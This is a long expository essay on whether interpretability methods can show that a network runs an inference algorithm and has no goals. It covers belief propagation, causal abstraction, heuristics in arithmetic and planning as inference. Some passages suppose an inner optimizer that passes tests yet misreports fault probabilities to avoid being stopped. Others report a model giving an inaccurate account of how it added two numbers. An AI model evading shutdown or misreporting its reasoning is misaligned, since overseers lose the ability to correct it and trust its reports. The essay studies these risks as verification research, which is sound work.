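In the March 2026 preprint *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Greg Coppola claims that every transformer whose feed-forward steps use the sigmoid performs belief propagation on some factor graph, whether its weights are "trained, random, or constructed". The sigmoid is a function that maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. This is one author's claim, although he reports checking the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

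Coppola reads the factor graph off the network. Each token position becomes a variable, the attention weights become the lines between variables, and the feed-forward weights become the factors. Attention gathers two beliefs, m₀ and m₁, and the feed-forward step combines them:

new belief = σ(w₀ × logit(m₀) + w₁ × logit(m₁) + b)

Here logit(m) is the log-odds of m, and the sigmoid σ turns log-odds back into a probability. With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, the formula is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence. For two positive tests in the fault example, each giving odds of 4.5 to 1, the formula gives 0.95, as before.

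Coppola's theorem places no such limit on the weights. If w₁ is −2, the second positive test counts twice as strongly against a fault, and the network outputs 0.18. Under the theorem, this network also performs belief propagation, in a "weighted" form, on a graph whose factors contain these weights.

How much such a match should change the odds of a hypothesis depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose someone puts the odds that a network contains an inner optimizer at 1 to 9. If Coppola is right, a search for a match with belief propagation is certain to succeed whether or not the network contains one, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. If instead networks with an inner optimizer passed a test 9%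 of the time and other networks passed it 90% of the time, the ratio would be 0.1, and passing would cut the odds to 1 to 90.

Coppola also offers a proof that a transformer run in a loop can simulate any Turing machine, and can therefore run any computer program, including a chess engine. If that construction works with sigmoids, a transformer that searches for winning moves also performs belief propagation on its own implicit graph.

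He anticipates the objection that the result is trivial. He calls the proof "definitional" because he constructs the graph to match the network's calculation. But he argues that the match is still informative, since nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation and its two steps line up with the algorithm's two steps. That may be a fair point about the architecture, but a property shared by every network in a class can't distinguish the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

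Other parts of the preprint make claims that could be checked against a particular network's trained weights and found false. Coppola argues that a sigmoid transformer which gives exact posteriors for every input on a declared graph must have w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0. He also predicts that its attention heads will find their neighbours by matching a single stored index. In his own experiment, he trained a transformer of about 5,000 parameters on random two-variable graphs, and its answers on new graphs were off by less than 0.001 on average. This doesn't settle whether the network matches his construction, because it used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of a sigmoid, and he concedes that its internal values need not correspond to the quantities in his proof.

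### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have raised this problem about computation in general. An early account held that a physical system runs a program if the system's states can be paired with the program's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at every moment, so its state at noon can be paired with the program's first state, its state a second later with the second, and so on. By this account the rock has run the program, and the same method works for any other program.

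David Chalmers replied that a program's state has parts, such as the separate cells of a memory. For a system to run the program, each of these parts must correspond to a distinct part of the system, and the system's parts must affect one another as the program's parts do. This must also hold for what would have happened if a part had held a different value. The mapping for the rock covers only the sequence of states that the rock went through, so the rock doesn't meet this requirement.

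Coppola's match largely satisfies Chalmers's condition, because the implicit graph copies the network's real causal structure. It is still uninformative, because Coppola chooses the algorithm after seeing the weights, just as Putnam chose the mapping after seeing the rock. A useful test has to restrict the choice of both algorithm and mapping, so researchers should name the factor graph and its tables before they examine the network, and then intervene on the network to see whether its parts affect one another as the algorithm requires.

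### One interchange intervention, step by step

In a small example tree, a hidden root is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two hidden branches, left and right, each copy the root with probability 0.9. Each branch has two visible leaves, and each leaf copies its branch with probability 0.8. A network receives the values of the four leaves and outputs the probability that the root is 1.

In belief propagation, each branch sends the root one message that summarises its pair of leaves. If both leaves are 1, the message gives odds of (0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04) to (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04), which is 0.58 to 0.10, or 5.8 to 1 in favour of a root of 1. If both are 0, the odds are 1 to 5.8, and if the leaves differ, the odds are even.

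Suppose researchers claim that the network works this way and that a particular group of activations in a middle layer holds the left branch's message. They can test the claim as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input with leaves 1, 1, 1, 1.
2. Run it on a source input with leaves 0, 0, 1, 0, and save the activations that supposedly hold the left message.
3. Run the base input again, overwrite those activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
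4. Make the same replacement in belief propagation, by hand, and compare the answers.

| Run | Left message | Right message | Correct answer under belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 0.97 |
| Source | 1 to 5.8 | 1 to 1 | 0.15 |
| Base with the source's left message | 1 to 5.8 | 5.8 to 1 | 0.50 |

The input pair is a good choice because neither run gives 0.50 on its own. The answer would stay at 0.97 if the activations had no effect, and fall to 0.15 if they carried the source run's whole answer. A different pair tests whether the activations carry information that the message should leave out. Left leaves of 1, 0 and of 0, 1 give the same message, so swapping the activations between two such runs should change nothing.

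This test also distinguishes algorithms that give the same answers on every input. A brute-force sum over the hidden branches gives the same answers as belief propagation, but its intermediate values are weights for whole combinations of branches, so none of them summarises the left leaves alone. The evidence for the tree transformers did not include such a swap.

Researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs and report the percentage of pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. This percentage is called interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 100% means the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and a lower score means it is an approximate one.

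### From single swaps to a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction turns these swaps into a definition of what it means for a network to run an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. They require two translations, τ for states and ω for interventions, such that for every permitted intervention i:

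τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

To test a match, someone changes the network, runs it and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. They also translate the change itself, make it in the algorithm and run that. For the match to be real, the two results must agree.

One example is a network that takes four numbers and decides whether the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. The algorithm computes "first pair equal" and "second pair equal" and compares the results. In the hand-built network, one hidden unit holds the first number minus the second, another holds the reverse, and both replace negative values with zero. The two units are equal exactly when the first two numbers are, so together they play the role of "first pair equal".

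Trained networks usually spread each quantity over many units. In networks trained on this task, Geiger and colleagues found no group of individual units that served as the algorithm's variables, but they found the variables after rotating the space of activations. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm requires. In belief propagation, messages depend on other messages, so researchers would also need what *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls recursive interchange interventions, which set a value to the result of an earlier swap.

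Swaps like these test the values that a hypothesis names. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described in 2022, also tests the parts that the hypothesis leaves out. Researchers replace each activation with its value from a randomly chosen input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, and then measure how much performance the network loses. In the tree network, they could take the left message from any input whose left leaves lead to the same message. For activations that supposedly play no role, they could use values from any input. If those activations do matter, the answers should get worse. Causal scrubbing is therefore relevant to premise 3 as well as premise 1, although only for the inputs that researchers try.

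Palumbo and colleagues proposed axioms for the same purpose in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). Roughly, the axioms require a description to approximate the network at each stage of the calculation as well as at the output. They tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause requires at least one of two statements to hold. They generated a million formulas that can be true and a million that can't. Five variables allow only 32 combinations of true and false, so a network could check them all. It could also follow chains of implications from clause to clause, as a textbook algorithm does. Both methods always give the right answer, so a researcher can distinguish them only by examining the intermediate stages.

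### Several algorithms can fit one network

An explanation can pass these tests without being the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation they could enumerate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed the exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, each in several different places in the network. They also looked first for circuits, which are subsets of the network that reproduce its behaviour, and then interpreted them. Many circuits computed the function perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons represented.

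The exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so few swaps could separate the candidates, and the problem may be milder for richer tasks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that it predict the network's behaviour and allow them to control it. For the safety argument, it would do no harm if several algorithms fitted the network, as long as none of them had goals. It would be serious if both belief propagation and an algorithm that ranks outcomes fitted. Nobody knows how to list every algorithm that fits a large network.

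Networks with the same accuracy can also differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 always answered correctly. The smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer in at least about 90% of swaps had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In a language model, the size of the smallest sufficient group of attention heads changed from two to three and back in the second half of training. Circuits also depend on how researchers pose the task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit that a standard method found. Researchers would therefore have to repeat an identification for each newly trained Predictor,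 and probably after further training of the same one.

### Flexible mappings can make almost anything fit

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

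- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Some setting of each layer can produce each output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Because each layer still contains the whole input in some form, a flexible enough mapping can extract that input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and choose activations that lead to the required output after a swap. Researchers then credit the network with a computation that the mapping performs. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it still holds when a description must match causal structure, the requirement that was supposed to answer Putnam.

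Experiments confirm this, even for networks that can't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They mapped a simple algorithm for this task onto language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange accuracy. On the task of comparing pairs, a flexible mapping exceeded 80% on a small random network. A 100% score on a trained network is therefore weak evidence if the mapping is flexible enough, because, as with Coppola's match, the score would have been high whatever the network was doing.

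### Making the test able to fail

Restricting the mapping to rotations or other linear functions helps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues followed a model with 410 million parameters that began to learn the names task only around training step 3,000. A flexible mapping gave near-perfect scores at every step, even before training, while the scores of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Some networks don't, so a researcher who restricts the mapping may miss a real message.

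Linear mappings can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain how, using an imaginary language model. One extra neuron in the model records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but it connects to nothing. A separate direction in the model's activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a mapping uses an axis halfway between the two, swapping along that axis between "the man" and "the woman" changes "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. They also found real mappings of this kind in a language model with about a billion parameters.

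Their other case is more worrying, because researchers had proposed it as a genuine variable. When Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, adds 27 and 64, it might store a "carry the one" signal. If so, replacing that signal with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation couldn't reliably produce this effect, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions the mapping had found. The model's accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently relied little on the supposed carry signal, though they note that networks can compensate for deleted parts, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof.

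The same check applies to the tree network. If researchers replace the supposed left message with an uninformative one, the base answer should fall from 0.97 to 0.85, because only the right branch's evidence remains. If it stays at 0.97, the network was getting the left leaves' evidence by another route, even if every swap had given the result that belief propagation predicts.

Researchers can test a mapping by repeating the whole search on a network with random weights and counting only the amount by which the trained network does better. This control would have exposed the 100% scores on the names task, and Coppola's match fails it because his theorem explicitly covers random weights. The control doesn't address the worry about hidden goals, though, because a random network does nothing useful, and beating one doesn't rule out that the trained network gives good answers by some means other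 than the known algorithm.

To tell a real match from a description that fits any network, researchers need to test rival algorithms. They should give each rival the same mapping and the same number of attempts, and pick inputs for which the rivals imply different results after a swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compared three algorithms for the task of comparing pairs. One, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, scored about 50% with every kind of mapping. Further experiments suggested that their flexible mapping was too small to find the copied item, so a low score may reflect a poor search rather than a wrong algorithm. A fair comparison for a Predictor would include at least one rival that chooses its answers for their effects, but nobody has yet described in detail what such a rival would look like inside a network of that size.

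Researchers can also hold out some interventions, fitting the mapping on one set of inputs and testing it on another. The two sets must differ in kind, because the flexible mappings in the 2025 experiments did well on new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks. Their scores collapsed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared during fitting. Geiger and colleagues treat this kind of test as the most important. They accept that a gerrymandered mapping may count as an implementation in a minimal sense, but argue that an explanation is valuable when it predicts behaviour in new circumstances. For example, if a child compares two pairs by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. For the tree network, researchers could fit the mapping on inputs whose left leaves agree and test it on inputs whose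 left leaves differ.

This reply is a persuasive account of explanation, but it is harder to use for safety. If an inner optimizer behaved normally except when a high answer would lead operators to stop a machine, it would pass every held-out test that left out such situations.

He and colleagues calculate how much testing a claim needs. They define D* as the average information per trial, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If α is the acceptable probability of a false certificate, then certifying a true claim takes at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. They describe two noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have the same output probabilities for every input. Input-output trials cannot tell them apart, but recording one internal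 unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

They then tested claims about seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters, recording each claim and its expected cost before the experiment. They certified 220 of 223, and 89% had costs within the predicted range. Coppola's theorem allows researchers to choose the algorithm after seeing the weights, and registering claims in advance prevents this. But these claims were mostly about which small groups of attention heads carry an answer. To certify belief propagation the same way, researchers would have to locate every message and show that the network computes it from the right inputs and uses it where the algorithm does.

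## What if the network uses many rules of thumb instead of the algorithm?

Researchers may find no belief propagation messages in a network that gives the right probabilities. The network may instead use a bag of heuristics, a collection of many narrow rules whose combined outputs give the right answer without any single general procedure. The best evidence that language models work this way comes from arithmetic, where the standard algorithm is familiar and the answers are easy to check.

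### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested language models on problems such as "226 − 68 =", using only numbers that the models encode as single tokens. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Pythia with 6.9 billion, and GPT-J. The detailed results are for the smaller Llama, which answered 95% of the problems correctly when neither number exceeded 300.

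Nikankin and colleagues first located the parts of the model that do arithmetic, using a method close to an interchange intervention. They ran the model on one sum, replaced the output of a single attention head or feed-forward layer with its value from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from the first answer, 158, towards the second, 38. Only a few attention heads mattered. Three of them copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position, where the feed-forward layers from layer 16 onwards produced the answer. When they replaced the activations of everything outside this circuit with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer.

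They then looked inside the later feed-forward layers at individual neurons, units that become active on certain inputs and raise or lower the scores of certain output tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers, which makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. By plotting each neuron's activity against both numbers in the sum, they found five kinds of rule:

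- Range: the neuron is active when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180.
- Modulo: it is active when a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- Pattern: it is active when a number has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Identical operands: it is active when both numbers are the same, and in subtraction it promotes the answer 0.
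- Multi-result: it promotes a small set of unrelated answers, and only in division.

For 226 − 68, one neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Suppose two pattern neurons are also active, one promoting numbers that end in 8 and the other promoting numbers with a 5 in the tens place, and that each neuron adds one vote:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Votes |
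|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer gets the most votes although no neuron has computed it, and the order of the votes doesn't matter. If the tens-digit neuron didn't respond to this sum, 158, 168 and 178 would tie.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the sums that activated the neuron most strongly. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched a rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. For a particular sum, switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to it lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. They conclude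 that the unordered combination of rules explains most of the model's accuracy, but they don't give a single percentage.

The model's errors also fit this account. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more rules applied on average when the model was wrong, but together they supported the right answer slightly less.

To see when the rules appear, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end supplied on average 79% of what all the rules contributed, and removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem cut accuracy almost to zero. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier algorithm. But the finished Pythia model got only 30% of additions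 and 4% of subtractions right, so the rules may develop differently in models that calculate well.

### Small networks that learned an algorithm

Much smaller networks have learned something closer to a general procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. For example, a 12-hour clock shows 2 o'clock six hours after 8. They trained their main network to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

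The network turns each number into an angle, as a clock face does, and adds the angles with trigonometric identities. It then scores every candidate answer c by:

cos(w × (a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. A wave with w = 30 degrees gives 2 a score of 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, a score of 0.87. A second wave with w = 150 degrees also gives 2 a score of 1, but gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. Adding the two waves gives the right answer a total score of 2 and its neighbours 0, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five such waves.

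Their evidence for this algorithm is stronger than the evidence for any inference algorithm in the small networks discussed earlier. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, and deleting all the others slightly improved performance.

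Correctly identifying the algorithm does not establish premise 3, the requirement that nothing else in the network affects the output. The network first memorised its training pairs, then formed the trigonometric circuit, and only afterwards lost the memorised answers, as a penalty on large weights removed them. During the middle stage, researchers could correctly identify the algorithm while the memorised answers still affected the outputs.

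Similar networks don't always learn the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. With ordinary attention, networks usually learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. With constant attention, they tended to learn another, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum, so the network can find the answer from the line. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, however, their average is close to the centre and the answer becomes unreliable. This multiplies the Clock's score by an extra factor:

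|cos(w × (a − b) / 2)|

Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the two methods apart by checking whether the scores depended on a − b. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Running several copies of the Pizza at different frequencies made up for its weak spots. One copy gave 33% accuracy, and three together gave 91%.

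Many of their networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements for later study. So even on a task this simple, researchers who knew both algorithms would not have recognised what most of the networks were doing.

### When is a collection of votes an algorithm?

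The trigonometric method also adds up votes, and no single wave gives a reliable answer. It looks like an algorithm because every wave follows the same formula and applies to every pair of numbers, so a short description covers the whole method. The rules in Llama have different forms and cover different sums. But there is no sharp line between an algorithm and a collection of rules, and a collection may turn out to be an algorithm that researchers have not recognised.

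*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron is active on a group of numbers that are close together at its frequency, and the answer is the number that the groups have in common.

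They also prove a bound on how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer's score beats every other answer's by at least a tenth of its own value. The bound is six frequencies at modulus 113 and only eight at ten times that modulus. These groups look much like Llama's modulo and range rules, so a researcher who studied the neurons one at a time could have mistaken this procedure for a bag of heuristics.

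*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes such a case. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies because they used the mathematical transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, the neurons formed clean groups, and the networks turned out to multiply by adding logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

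Work on larger models supports both descriptions. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* summarises how Anthropic's researchers traced the way their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a stored fact, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The researchers describe this as several heuristics working together rather than a coherent program, because almost nothing inside the model represented the full answer until the last layers. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

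But the model uses the stored fact in more than one kind of sum. The same component was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which required adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports even more reuse in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February. It represents these numbers as positions on circles, and it seems to use the same addition module for several tasks. Nikankin and colleagues think such circles are only part of the mechanism, because they found many other kinds of rule. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels, but nobody seems to have shown in detail how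 the circles produce the rules.

### Shortcuts past the steps

A network can also produce the same answers as a step-by-step procedure without following its steps. The textbook way to find out whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s is to read through it, switching the running answer between "even" and "odd" at each 1. A transformer could instead count all the 1s in a single attention step and check whether the total is odd. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when a procedure needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, only a shortcut can produce the answer in one pass.

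Two of the inference networks described earlier, the tree transformers and the one-layer network trained on Mess3, seem to use shortcuts instead of the textbook procedure. Some shortcuts, such as counting, are exact. Others work only on familiar inputs. For example, the transformer that Agarwal and colleagues weakened used a shortcut that failed on longer sequences.

In schoolbook addition, carries move from right to left, so the first digit of the answer can depend on all the others, as in 99,999 + 1. *Understanding addition in transformers* examines a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right. The network handles the digits in parallel streams and uses different methods for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. The researchers used this analysis to predict that the network would do badly on a rare kind of sum, and experiments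 confirmed the prediction.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic. At the position where the model gives its answer, probes could read the last digit of each number being added, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. The researchers conclude that training on a limited range can give a model an orderly representation of numbers without a rule for addition beyond that range.

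### Does a bag of heuristics defeat an identification?

If a network's answers come from many heuristics, the claim that it runs belief propagation is false, however closely they match the algorithm's. Researchers may still say that the network approximates belief propagation on the inputs they tested, and this can support predictions about other inputs. Suppose they draw 10,000 inputs at random from some population and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. They can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from that population. This bound holds whatever the mechanism is, but it doesn't apply to inputs from another population or guarantee agreement on any particular input.

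In the fault example, a network could use three rules instead of belief propagation: report 0.82 after one positive test, 0.95 after two and 0.99 after three or more. If the tests in its training data never conflict, it agrees with belief propagation to within 0.01 on every sequence of positive results. But after three positive results and two negative ones, it still reports 0.99. The correct probability is 0.59, because a positive result multiplies the odds of a fault by 4.5 and a negative one divides them by 8. A network that passed messages would get this right, because it would update the odds for each result, even in a new combination.

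Finding the algorithm inside a network can support predictions about unfamiliar inputs, which showing that its outputs match the algorithm's on familiar inputs can't do. It supports those predictions only where the network still runs the same steps. Even the trigonometric network can only give answers for the 113 numbers in its vocabulary.

Researchers could instead use the bag of rules itself as algorithm A in premise 1 and list its rules. This would be worthwhile, since the analysis of five-digit addition shows that understanding a patchwork can reveal where it fails. But the list would be long. For each operation in Llama, 9% of the important neurons, or about 290, matched none of the rules, and a neuron could count as matching a rule even if up to 40% of the sums that activated it most strongly fell outside that rule. The list would also cover only one skill. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic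 Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the arithmetic neurons ruined a model's arithmetic but left many of its other abilities largely intact. For a Predictor that answers questions about almost anything, researchers would need such a list for every subject.

### Are rules of thumb evidence against goals?

Finding many rules of thumb is arguably also evidence that the network has no goals. An inner optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, searches over candidate outputs, and Llama's arithmetic circuit contains no such search. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the input and promotes a fixed set of answers, and none evaluates the consequences of giving an answer. A network made only of such rules would store no objective for a search to use.

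A network that uses many rules of thumb is also less likely to show some patterns of error. LawZero's mental-health chatbot example assumes that errors are independent, which would be more reasonable if they came from thousands of unrelated rules.

A network that uses many rules of thumb can still be goal-directed under Fornasiere and colleagues' definition, which requires a preference between outcomes but not a search. In tic-tac-toe, a player who follows two rules, "complete a line if you can" and "otherwise block your opponent's", steers towards winning without considering any future position.

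The same could happen in the fault example. Suppose each of a network's thousand rules slightly lowers the reported probability of a fault in some situation where operators tend to stop the machine, such as during an inspection or after a recent breakdown. None of these rules represents the goal of keeping the machine running, and many would look like ordinary errors if read one at a time. Together they would keep the machine running when it should stop. If training rewarded the network for uninterrupted operation, it would strengthen every rule that helped, so the separate errors would have a common cause.

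The case against goals seems stronger to me as a matter of definition, but it depends on how the rules arose. If training didn't reward outcomes, I see little reason why a thousand separate rules would all favor the same outcome, unless the data were biased toward it. Finding many rules of thumb is therefore better evidence against goals when researchers also know that training was consequence-invariant.

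A bag of rules and a search also respond differently to obstacles. If operators began stopping the machine for a new reason, a search could find a new way to avoid being stopped, while a bag would need a rule that happened to cover the case. Researchers could test for this by blocking the usual route to a suspected outcome and checking whether the network reaches it another way. Failure would suggest that the network has no general search for that outcome, but a network without one might still pass, because a large bag may already cover many situations.

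Finding heuristics in one task is also weak evidence about the rest of the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds with rules of thumb, but *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when the model writes rhyming verse, it chooses the word that will end a line before writing the rest of the line. In one mathematical example, it starts from the number the calculation should reach and produces steps that lead there. Choosing an end point and working towards it is much closer to planning than anything in its addition, and researchers have also found planning in some game-playing networks.

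## Does recognising an inference algorithm rule out planning?

Recognising an inference algorithm in a network does not rule out planning, because a system can plan by running one. Such a system treats its own action as an unknown variable, assumes it has reached its goal, and works out which action probably got it there. Researchers call this planning as inference. Levine derives it in full in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) and credits earlier versions to Todorov (2008) and Toussaint (2009), among others.

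If a network plans this way, it follows a named inference algorithm, so premise 1 of the safety argument can be true. But premise 2 is false, because the algorithm selects outputs for their effects.

### The fault calculation with an action in it

In the fault example, belief propagation gave a 0.82 probability of a fault after a positive test. Suppose a system now controls the machine and can either stop it for repairs or keep it running. The machine will last the week with probability 0.9 if the system stops it, and 0.2 otherwise. The same factor graph serves for both problems:

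| Part of the graph | Diagnosis | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown variable | Fault: present or absent | Action: stop or keep running |
| Starting weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Table | Chance of a positive test: 0.9 or 0.2 | Chance of lasting the week: 0.9 or 0.2 |
| Observation | The test was positive | The machine lasts the week |
| Answer | 0.82 for a fault | 0.82 for stopping |

The diagnosis and the decision differ only in the observation. The positive test has happened, while the system only supposes that the machine will last the week. The arithmetic is the same, so an interchange intervention that replaces the message (0.9, 0.2) with (0.1, 0.8) would lower the answer to 0.11 in both cases.

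### Planning several steps ahead

Levine's derivation covers decisions that take many steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the state changes, perhaps partly by chance. A reward r(s, a) scores each action in each state. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable for each step, which he calls the optimality variable, and sets its probability of being "yes" to exp(r(s, a)). A "yes" means that the goal is reached at that step. A probability can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the problem.

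Conditioning on "yes" at every step gives each possible course of events this weight:

P(course, given success) ∝ P(course) × exp(total reward)

If chance plays no part, the course of action with the highest total reward is the most probable, and the probability of any other falls exponentially with the gap between its total reward and the highest.

To find the next action, the system doesn't need to list every course. It can use a backward message, β(s, a), the probability of success at every step from now on if the system takes action a in state s. Belief propagation computes it from the last step to the first:

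β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × β(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and β(s′) is the average of β(s′, a′) over the actions available in s′. The posterior probability of each action is proportional to β(s, a).

Suppose the system can order a spare part on Monday, and on Tuesday it can repair the machine or keep running it. With the part in stock, repairing gives a success weight of 0.9 and running gives 0.2. Without it, repairing gives 0.1 and running still gives 0.2. Ordering costs money, so it has a weight of 0.8, and not ordering has a weight of 1. The message from Tuesday back to Monday is the average weight of Tuesday's two actions, which is 0.55 with the part and 0.15 without it. Ordering therefore has a total weight of 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and not ordering has 0.15, so the posterior probability of ordering is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.15), or about 0.75.

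Ordering the part brings no benefit on Monday. All the value of ordering reaches Monday through the message from Tuesday, so the system is taking a costly step now for the sake of a later one, even though each operation is ordinary belief propagation.

Taking logarithms makes the connection with planning algorithms explicit. Write Q(s, a) for the logarithm of β(s, a) and V(s) for the logarithm of β(s). If chance plays no part, and leaving out a constant for the number of actions, the recursion becomes:

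Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

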